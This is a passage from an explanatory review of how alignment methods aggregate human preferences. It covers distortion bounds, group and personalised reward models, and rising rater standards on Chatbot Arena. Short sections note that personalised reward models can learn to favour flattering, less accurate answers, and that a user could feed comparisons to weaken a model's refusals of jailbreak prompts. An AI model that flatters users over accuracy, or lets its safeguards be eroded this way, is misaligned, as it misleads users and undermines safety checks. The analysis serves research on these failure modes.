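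The researchers assume that every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and that these utilities are comparable between people. Each person follows her own Bradley–Terry formula and chooses x over y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))). The constant k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they value more. They consider one prompt at a time and leave out the problem of generalising to others. Under these assumptions, if each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

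(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The following population nearly reaches that bound. About 10.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.05. The first group almost always votes for the special answer, and the much larger second group votes against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer's average utility is 0.105 and every other answer's is 0.045. The data doesn't show which answer is special, so a method that has to pick from many answers will almost certainly miss it.

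This happens because σ flattens as the difference in utility grows. With k = 4.6, a person whose utilities differ by 0.5 chooses the better answer 91% of the time, and doubling the difference to 1 raises that only to 99%. More erratic raters would reveal more about the strength of their preferences, because how often they make mistakes depends on how much they care. The bound is only 1.08 when k = 1, and it grows without limit as raters become perfectly reliable.

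If each rater judges several pairs, the lower bound no longer applies to every method, because a method could use patterns within one person's choices. It still applies to methods that rarely write an answer that loses to every other answer. These include RLHF and *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. In the example with C, NLHF would always write A.

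Gölz and colleagues compare the methods with and without a limit on how far the trained model may move from the starting model. The numbers below are for k = 4.6.

| Method | No limit on movement | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with k |

The exponential result requires a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. Suppose nearly every comparison includes an answer that most people love but the starting model almost never writes. The reward model then scores the other answers mostly by how often they beat this favourite, because the data contains few comparisons among them. An answer that a tiny minority loves can score higher than one that most people find tolerable, because the minority's votes give it a few more wins against the favourite.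 The limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point keeps it from writing the favourite, so it ends up writing the minority's answer, which few people like.

This could happen when a developer reuses old comparisons between other models' answers, but it is less of a worry when the rated answers come from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be in that case, only that its worst case is worse than NLHF's. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't picked independently. They see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

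All of these figures are worst cases over imaginary populations, so they do not estimate how much satisfaction current chatbots lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using real people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure satisfaction. Under NLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. Coffee is an uncontroversial subject, and choosing among four drinks is far simpler than choosing among all possible replies.

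### Answers that most people would accept

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not whether she would also have accepted the other. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that alignment data loses many widely acceptable answers this way. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak. A developer who trains towards a single winner teaches the model only one of these answers.

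Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt, which had three answers, and they could mark any number of them as acceptable. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. If only the most accepted answer counted for each prompt, the answer in position A would win on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But a majority of judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so C was nearly as acceptable as the others.

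The 79% figure cannot show that participants' acceptances reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. A's apparent dominance may also be partly an artifact of how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the prompts had no unique winner.

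Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A real one scores every answer rather than keeping only the winner, and it gives two equally popular answers about the same score. The less popular answer is lost later, when training with a small β turns a slight difference in scores into a near-certain choice. Their point about the question format is stronger. Someone who finds both dates acceptable still has to pick one, and a dataset of such picks doesn't show whether the other answer was unacceptable or a good second choice.

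### When pooling is reasonable

Pooling raters' judgments works well when their disagreement is mostly error. If one answer is better and each rater independently recognises this 70% of the time, a majority of 5 raters is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Ge and colleagues accept that the usual way of fitting a reward model suits this situation, in which raters make noisy estimates of a common truth. Judging whether an answer contains a factual mistake is one example. When raters disagree about values, there may be no common truth to estimate.

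Real differences in taste need not cause harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The proof also requires a mild condition that common distributions meet. The Pell Grant example breaks the same-distribution assumption, because the information matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others, while people's opinions of the alternative content vary much less. Pooling is therefore most dangerous for answers with unusually high stakes for a minority. A developer may be able to guess which topics involve such answers before collecting any votes.

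The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel, which also has an advantage: a fanatic's choice in a pairwise vote counts the same as anyone else's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Giving stronger preferences more weight would also give raters a reason to exaggerate.

A company that offers one model to the public also has to choose some default behaviour, even if it keeps every rater's judgment separate, and the Borda winner is often a sensible compromise. In the example with C, no rater ranks B last, while 40% rank A last.

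The need for compromise depends on whether everyone has to get the same answer. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally large groups, each of which assigns a utility of 1 to its own favourite answer and 0 to any other. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, however well it represents the disagreement. A policy that uses each person's group membership achieves 1. In the coffee experiment, a method that used group membership reduced the worst-served group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. The method requires data on which groups people belong to, both when they rate answers and when they later use the model, and most preference datasets do not record this.

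## Reward models that represent more than one view

How a reward model can represent different views depends on what the data records about the raters. The model can give each answer a range of scores, a score for each group of raters, or a score for each person. Scores tailored more closely to a person need more data about that person and can fail in new ways, for example by rewarding flattery.

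### A range of scores for each answer

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on the Borda count, needs no information about the raters. It uses ordinary comparisons, but the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. A wide distribution means that people value the answer very differently. In one version the distribution is a bell curve, and the model outputs its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The predicted vote is

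P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Φ comes from the normal distribution and converts a number into a probability, as σ does in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. The model predicts that A wins 92% of votes if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so it can show two groups of voters who disagree as two separate peaks.

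The researchers measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves:

r² = (variance of mean scores between answers) / (variance of mean scores between answers + average variance within an answer)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness judgments and 0.77 on its harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The method detected the mixture of standards without any label showing which one each rater had used.

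A developer can use the distribution to be cautious, scoring each answer by the 1st percentile instead of the mean. The ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of the jailbreak pairs. The version with evenly spaced scores did so in 32.1% of them when it used the mean, but in only 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, two points below the ordinary model's. All of the improvement on the jailbreak pairs therefore came from using the 1st percentile, and the model trained on harmlessness alone still did much better on them.

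Caution is the wrong response to some disagreements. Scores for information about the Pell Grant would also vary widely, and a cautious score would make a model even less likely to mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers whose scores vary widely, which would help them tell a dangerous answer from one that a minority badly needs.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) raises another objection, that distributional preference learning ignores how a rater's tastes persist from one choice to the next. Raters who chose the rocket story would probably also choose a simple answer about volcanoes. The method gives each volcano answer a range of scores but doesn't record which scores belong to the same people. It can show a developer that users will disagree, but not which answer to give to whom.

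### Separating quality from disagreement

The spread is also hard to estimate. A 60–40 vote fits two answers whose scores have standard deviations of 1 and means 0.36 apart, but it fits equally well with standard deviations of 3 and means 1.07 apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that collecting more comparisons cannot remove this ambiguity. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

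Such a change does not affect which answer ranks higher, even when the ranking uses the 1st percentile. The ambiguity matters more across prompts, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. Their votes do not set a common unit for different prompts, so a developer cannot safely conclude that people disagree more about one topic than another. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the standard deviations learned from comparisons alone were also strongly correlated with the means, so they added little information about disagreement.

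Their remedy is to add *anchor labels*, which record whether each answer, judged by itself, passes a low and a high threshold of quality. This amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the share of judgments above each, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If another answer passes them 69% and 50% of the time, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

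When the researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with several votes per comparison, anchor labels raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The labels did not improve accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P, but they did when the researchers trained the models on a larger dataset.

These results do not yet show that the method measures human disagreement. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge. Each answer received one fixed verdict, but the proof assumes that verdicts vary as people's opinions do. The labels also contained information about quality that the competing models did not receive, which may account for part of the gain. Asking several people to judge each answer would be a better test.

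Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model variation in how strongly people hold a preference. Ordinary DPO uses one value of β for every comparison. MixDPO learns a distribution of values and averages over it:

loss = −ln( average over β of σ(β · Δ) )

Here Δ measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer than the starting model did. The method needs no group labels. On PRISM's ratings from real people, with every demographic group weighted equally, it favoured raters' recorded choices more strongly on average than DPO did. A few large margins can raise that average, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean the method predicted more choices correctly. Since β is always positive, the model still ranks the same answer first for everyone. It can represent people who prefer the story to the facts more or less strongly, but not people who prefer the facts.

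### A separate reward model for each group

If the data shows which choices came from the same rater, a developer can look for groups of raters with similar preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains one reward model per group, then a single language model that serves the worst-off group as well as possible. The method requires an ID for each rater but no demographic information.

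The developer decides on the number of groups in advance and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model under which her choices are most probable. If her three choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under one model and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 under another, the products are 0.336 and 0.12, so she joins the first group.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

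Once the groups settle, the language model trains on this objective:

maximise over π:  min over groups u of [ average of r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model in its favour.

Suppose the two moon-landing camps each value their favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy writes each answer half the time. It would do the same if the camps were 99% and 1% of raters, because group size doesn't enter the objective. If both camps valued a third answer at 0.6, the best policy would always write that one.

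Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method only on simulated raters. In the first experiment, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance. The grouping algorithm sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds.

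The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare answers from the trained language models with those of the starting model. With MaxMin-RLHF, the second group's win rate across three datasets was between 55.6% and 60.0%, compared with 45.0% to 46.0% for ordinary RLHF trained on the ten-to-one data. However, MaxMin-RLHF had learned its rewards from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF trained on equal groups. Compared with that, it raised the second group's win rate by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences this small may be due to chance.

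A more basic problem is that the objective compares scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero. If every score in one group's reward model happened to be 5 points higher, the algorithm would rarely treat that group as the worst off. A developer could reduce the problem by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model. The groups' scores would still be in different units, because raters who choose more consistently produce larger gaps in scores.

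Ignoring group size protects a minority with a lot at stake, such as the students who need the Pell Grant. It also protects a small group of raters who want help with something dangerous, so the developer has to decide which groups' wishes count before the algorithm balances them.

### Personal weights on shared features

A group can still contain people with opposite tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one.

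Training a complete reward model for each person would take far too much data. A common solution is to let everyone share a set of features and give each user her own weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. Answer 1 has values of (0.9, 0.2) and answer 2 has (0.6, 0.9).

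| Weights | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: (1, 0.2) | 0.94 | 0.78 | Answer 1 |
| Beth: (0.4, 1) | 0.56 | 1.14 | Answer 2 |
| Average: (0.7, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.96 | Answer 2 |

With averaged weights, everyone gets answer 2, including Anna. With personal weights, each user gets the answer she prefers.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the features and the raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with a code for each rater. Nobody has to name the features, and they may not match any single word such as "brevity". For a new user, the researchers keep the features fixed and fit only her weights to her choices, using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that works with little data.

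Barreto and colleagues also show when knowing the user helps. If z is the probability that a given user prefers answer A, then

- choosing before knowing the user satisfies her with probability max(average z, 1 − average z)
- choosing after knowing the user satisfies her with probability average of max(z, 1 − z)

If the 60–40 split in the moon-landing vote comes from two firm camps, with z values of 1 and 0, knowing the user raises satisfaction from 60% to 100%. If every rater is torn, with a z of 0.6, knowing the user leaves satisfaction at 60%. Personalisation can therefore only make use of differences between people, not one person's indecision.

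To test their model, the researchers simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Adjusting the final layer of an ordinary reward model for each user did no better than leaving it alone, so it mattered that the features came from data that distinguished between raters. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did about as well as chance. Thirty comparisons were enough for the model to adapt well, and the answers it then chose from up to 40 candidates suited the simulated users better than those an unpersonalised model chose.

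The researchers also ran a test in which existing reward models trained on human data stood in for users, although the test was described as modelling groups of real users. With 50 comparisons from each new stand-in, personal weights matched or beat the unpersonalised model in most cases. The researchers had removed examples on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on cases where personalisation could improve results.

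*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduces *variational preference learning* (VPL), which replaces the fitted weights with a *latent variable*, a set of numbers that summarises a user's tastes. One network estimates these numbers from several of the user's comparisons, and the reward model takes them as an extra input when it scores an answer. The method worked on three simulated robotics tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. On one language dataset, Barreto and colleagues' model had about the same accuracy as VPL (61.6% versus 61.5%).

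VPL can stop personalising without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that when users supply few comparisons and the reward model is very flexible, training can produce a model that ignores the latent variable and scores answers the same way for everyone. To counter this, they invent an opposite for each rater by reversing all the rater's choices, and train the first network to give the pair mirrored summaries. This reduced the problem and improved predictions.

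A system may be able to learn a user's tastes without labelled comparisons from that user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranker that needs no such comparisons and matched VPL on three datasets. However, the evaluation measured how closely the selected text overlapped with a reference text, and a user might prefer an answer with quite different wording.

### Results with real raters

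Simulated raters have definite tastes by design, while real ones may not. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal weights in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a dataset from about 15,000 people in five countries. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so comparing accuracy with and without the personal parts shows how much they contribute. In Community Alignment, with 200 users who had judged a median of 225 pairs each, the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same when only users with at least 250 pairs were included. In PRISM, too, a person's own weights predicted her choices no better than the weights of another person chosen at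 random.

Personal weights did not help new users either. The researchers fitted them for 60 people outside the training group, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons from each. The personal weights were never more accurate than the shared ones, and with 5 comparisons they were 1.2 points less accurate. For these people, the shared weights were 2.9 points more accurate than the original reward model. Data from many raters improved predictions by giving a better estimate of their common taste, not by capturing how they differed.

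The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. For 60 simulated users with planted preferences, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights predicted 52%. When the researchers inserted an artificial preference into PRISM's data, with half the users wanting more of a property and half wanting less, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data per person to detect a preference that strong. But the simulated users judged only pairs in which they had a clear favourite, whereas real raters also judge pairs they barely care about.

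The result also conflicts with earlier reports that personal weights help real users. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same formula of shared features and personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published software formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could recognise rejected answers by their punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

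These results don't prove that people have the same tastes, since Kirk and colleagues found real differences in PRISM in how people ranked models and judged shared prompts. Those differences may be too small relative to raters' inconsistency to predict individual choices, or the fixed features that Eldagla and colleagues took from one reward model may not capture them. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out weaker preferences or ones that their features represent differently. Still, the large gains from 10 to 30 comparisons come from simulated users, and the direct test on real people found none.

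Short questionnaires are especially risky because an indifferent user can appear to have a clear taste. If she chooses at random between short and long answers, at least four of her five choices will point the same way 37.5% of the time. With 30 choices, at least 24 will point the same way only about 0.14% of the time. More comparisons reduce this error, but they do not help if her answers depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question, because the model would then adapt to the questionnaire rather than to her. Her weights may also need revising if her preferences change.

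### Steerable models without rater identities

Personal weights raise a privacy problem. Even if a code hides a rater's name, a long series of her choices may reveal her politics, religion or health. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use comparisons from a crowd, without recording who made which choice, to train a *steerable* model, which can be adjusted to a new user.

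P3L first converts each option into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. If half the crowd wants a robot arm to reach left and half wants it to reach right, the differences average almost zero but vary widely from left to right, so the analysis finds that direction. P3L keeps both ends of each direction as possible preferences.

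A new user's comparisons determine how much weight each end gets. Suppose each of her choices has a probability of 0.8 if she prefers "right" and 0.2 if she prefers "left". If these are the only two possibilities, they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the resulting reward favours reaching right. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with simulated users in driving and robotics tasks, not on language models. The table gives results for a robot arm with four possible targets and a kitchen robot with four possible jobs. It also includes a version of P3L that used rater identities.

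| Result | One reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: choices predicted | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Kitchen: choices predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Kitchen: preferred job completed | 0% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

Removing identities only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting choices, but in the kitchen the robot almost never did the job the user wanted. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still work poorly for training. In a separate test with users whose preferences were missing from the training data, anonymous P3L needed only 30 comparisons per user to predict 94% of choices on the arm task and 78% on the driving task.

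P3L may learn less about the crowd's preferences than its description suggests. Reversing a recorded choice only changes the sign of one difference, and those signs affect principal component analysis only through the average difference. When the crowd is evenly split, the directions the analysis finds mainly describe how the options vary, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new user. This is good for the raters' privacy. But chatbot answers may vary most in something like length, and the analysis could miss a smaller difference that matters greatly to a few people.

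Anonymous training data also does not protect the privacy of a new user, whose weights are a profile of her tastes. Barreto and colleagues note that a user's weights are few enough to be learned locally. A company could keep them on her device, but it would still learn something about her if its servers used them to write her answers.

### Limits on personalisation

A reward model that predicts a user's choices accurately can still serve her badly. Suppose she tends to choose answers that agree with her, and the model scores answers on accuracy, with a weight of 1, and agreement, with a weight of 0.8. A correct answer that contradicts her, with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for agreement, scores 0.98. A flattering, less accurate answer, with 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for agreement, scores 1.22. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since she does choose this way.

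Harmful requests create a similar problem. A user who always chooses the most useful answer, whatever she asks for, would supply the same kind of data as the helpfulness judgments that led a reward model to favor many harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. She could also do this deliberately to weaken the model's refusals.

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. A developer could give these features the same weight for every user and let only the weights on style vary. This would not be enough in the flattery example, because the weight on accuracy is already 1 and agreement still outweighs it. Capping the weight on agreement at 0.4 would reverse the result, and the correct answer would score 0.94 and the flattering one 0.86.

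A cap works only if the gap in accuracy is large enough, so a minimum standard is safer for serious harms. The system would first remove answers that fail a shared test of safety or accuracy, then use personal weights to choose among the rest. Beth would get short answers and Anna detailed ones, but neither could use her weights to get instructions for a weapon. People also disagree about where to set the standard, particularly on contested political or medical questions, and a standard that covers too much would impose the majority's view again.

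A developer also has to decide how much evidence to require before personalising at all. Eldagla and colleagues' training objective penalises the size of each user's personal part, which keeps her weights close to the shared ones unless her choices clearly support a departure. They also suggest using their comparison between shared and personal weights to check whether a dataset supports individual reward models before deployment. A developer could apply the same check to each user by setting aside some of her comparisons, repeating a few of them on another day, and using her personal weights only if they predict those choices better than the shared ones do.

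## Evidence that preferences change over time

A reward model, whether pooled or personal, describes the judgments people gave when the developer collected the data. Five things can make later judgments different:

- People change their minds. A rater who once liked detailed answers may tire of them after reading hundreds, or the AI systems she uses may change her taste.
- Different people do the rating. A company may hire in another country, or a chatbot may attract a new kind of user.
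- Prompts change. Users who began by asking for poems may now ask for code, and want different things from the answer.
- The answers improve. If one answer contains an obvious error, accuracy decides the comparison. If both are accurate, raters choose by length or tone.
- The rating instructions change. A company that finds its model too wordy may tell raters to stop rewarding length.

Each of these could explain why short answers won 40% of comparisons one year and 60% the next, but each calls for treating the old votes differently. If people have changed their minds, the old votes are misleading and should count for less. If the company has only hired different raters, the old votes still reflect the preferences of the people who cast them. If users have moved from poems to code, both sets of votes may be accurate for the kinds of prompts they were collected on.

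Changes in prompts are the easiest to document. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share of English prompts on Chatbot Arena fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, while mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports significant shifts over time, between groups of users and between regions. For example, it contrasts an early request for sentences containing the word "impartial" with a request five months later for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Different votes on such different requests do not show that anyone's preferences have changed.

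### When the mix of raters changes

Suppose one group of raters picks the short answer 80% of the time and another group picks it 20% of the time. At first the first group supplies 70% of the votes, and later it supplies 40%. The share of votes for the short answer is

- before: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- after: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The majority label changes from "short" to "long", though nobody has changed their mind. If the starting language model were equally likely to write either answer, training it on the old votes with β = 0.1 would make it write the short one 99% of the time. Training it on the new votes instead would make it write the short one 8% of the time.

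A changing mix can also hide a real change. Suppose that over the same period both groups come to prefer short answers more, with the first group now picking them 90% of the time and the second 30%. The pooled figure still falls from 62% to 54% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54), even though both groups pick short answers more often than before.

A developer who knows each rater's group can correct for this by weighting the new votes as if the first group still supplied 70% of them. In the original example this gives 62% again, and in the second it gives 72%, which shows the real change. But if the chatbot's users have changed along with its raters, the uncorrected figure may be a better guide to what users now want. A developer who doesn't know the groups can still follow the same people over time to learn whether they have changed their minds.

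### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the people judging had changed instead. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names.

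To separate changes in the judges from changes in the models, the researchers kept only votes on models that stayed the same. These were dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and open models with fixed weights. They excluded votes on names such as "gemini-pro", which can refer to a newer model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

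Chen and colleagues describe a voter by a threshold r, the minimum quality she accepts in an answer. She votes "both are bad" when she perceives both answers as below r. Suppose she rates answer A at 6 out of 10 and answer B at 4. With a threshold of 5 she votes for A, and with a threshold of 7 she votes "both are bad", though she still considers A better. Stricter voters should therefore reject both answers more often but still favour the same model when they do choose.

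The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself at other times:

probability of a "both are bad" vote = (a constant for the pair) + b × (months since May 2023)

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so b measures the change in verdicts on the same models. By this measure, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1%. The share of votes for either answer fell, while the share of ties didn't change.

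The ranking of the models was steadier. In the 2024 data, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. That share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but the votes from those months are few and cover a small set of early models.

The models on the site improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, meaning that better answers bring no lasting rise in satisfaction.

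The exact size of the drift is uncertain because few pairs of models stayed on the site for long. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that stayed in use for about two months or less. The fifteen-month trend therefore combines data from many short, overlapping periods. Only fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common for all fourteen, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of 5.3 months. For pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 percentage points a month. Most of these results fit a drift of one to two points a month.

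### Other explanations for the rise

Harder prompts could produce a pattern similar to the one stricter voters would produce. If visitors ask harder questions, both models fail more often, but the stronger model may still win its usual share of the remaining votes. Companies can also run an unchanged model with new settings, and the website changed many times. Chen and colleagues checked these possibilities by repeating their analysis on different parts of the data.

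| Analysis | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Trend within the periods between website changes | 1.03 |
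| Same voter, observed over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair over a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The trend appears in all of these checks, but it is about a quarter smaller for easy prompts, so harder questions may account for part of it. The best check would compare verdicts on identical prompts, which the researchers could not do because the public log contains no text. They found a rise of 1.61 points a month for prompts flagged in the log as recurring frequently, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no change.

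The strongest evidence that people became stricter comes from comparing each voter with their own earlier votes. Among 24,508 voters observed over at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. It would have disappeared in this comparison if Arena had merely attracted harsher voters. However, the log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office or family, and some of the change within a voter could come from different people voting.

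People who joined later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Voting on Arena could not have made them harsher, unless they had voted earlier from another address. They may have brought higher expectations from other chatbots, or been a different kind of person from the early visitors.

Some of the rise was too sudden to be a gradual change in expectations. The estimated share of "both are bad" votes jumped by 8.7 points on 7 August 2024, when the site's traffic surged. It also jumped by 5.0 points in May, when GPT-4o arrived. Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a stronger model, which is evidence against the idea that a new model makes its rivals look worse. The August jump seems more likely to come from a change in who was voting. Leaving out the final week lowers the overall trend only slightly, to 1.56 points a month.

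The researchers attribute the general rise to *adaptation*. The psychologist Harry Helson argued in 1964 that people judge each new thing against a reference level formed by everything similar they have experienced. Exposure to better chatbots would raise that level. The data fit this account but can't confirm it. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more from an answer or became better at spotting its flaws.

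The drift affected nearly all models alike. Of eighteen models with many votes, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company watching one of them would have thought its unchanged model was getting worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

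This drift matters most for training data in which people judge each answer by itself. A thumbs-up, a score from 1 to 5 or a label such as "good" may have meant something different in 2023 than in 2024. Choices between two answers seem less affected, but the evidence for this covers only how often the stronger model won. Tastes in length or tone could have changed without changing that rate, if the changes helped the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others. Arena's visitors are volunteers interested in comparing AI models, and other people's standards may have risen more slowly.

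### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

The Arena log has few cases of the same person judging the same thing twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, around such repeats. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past drinking and past violent crimes.

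Each session contained 60 choices, and sessions were up to three days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

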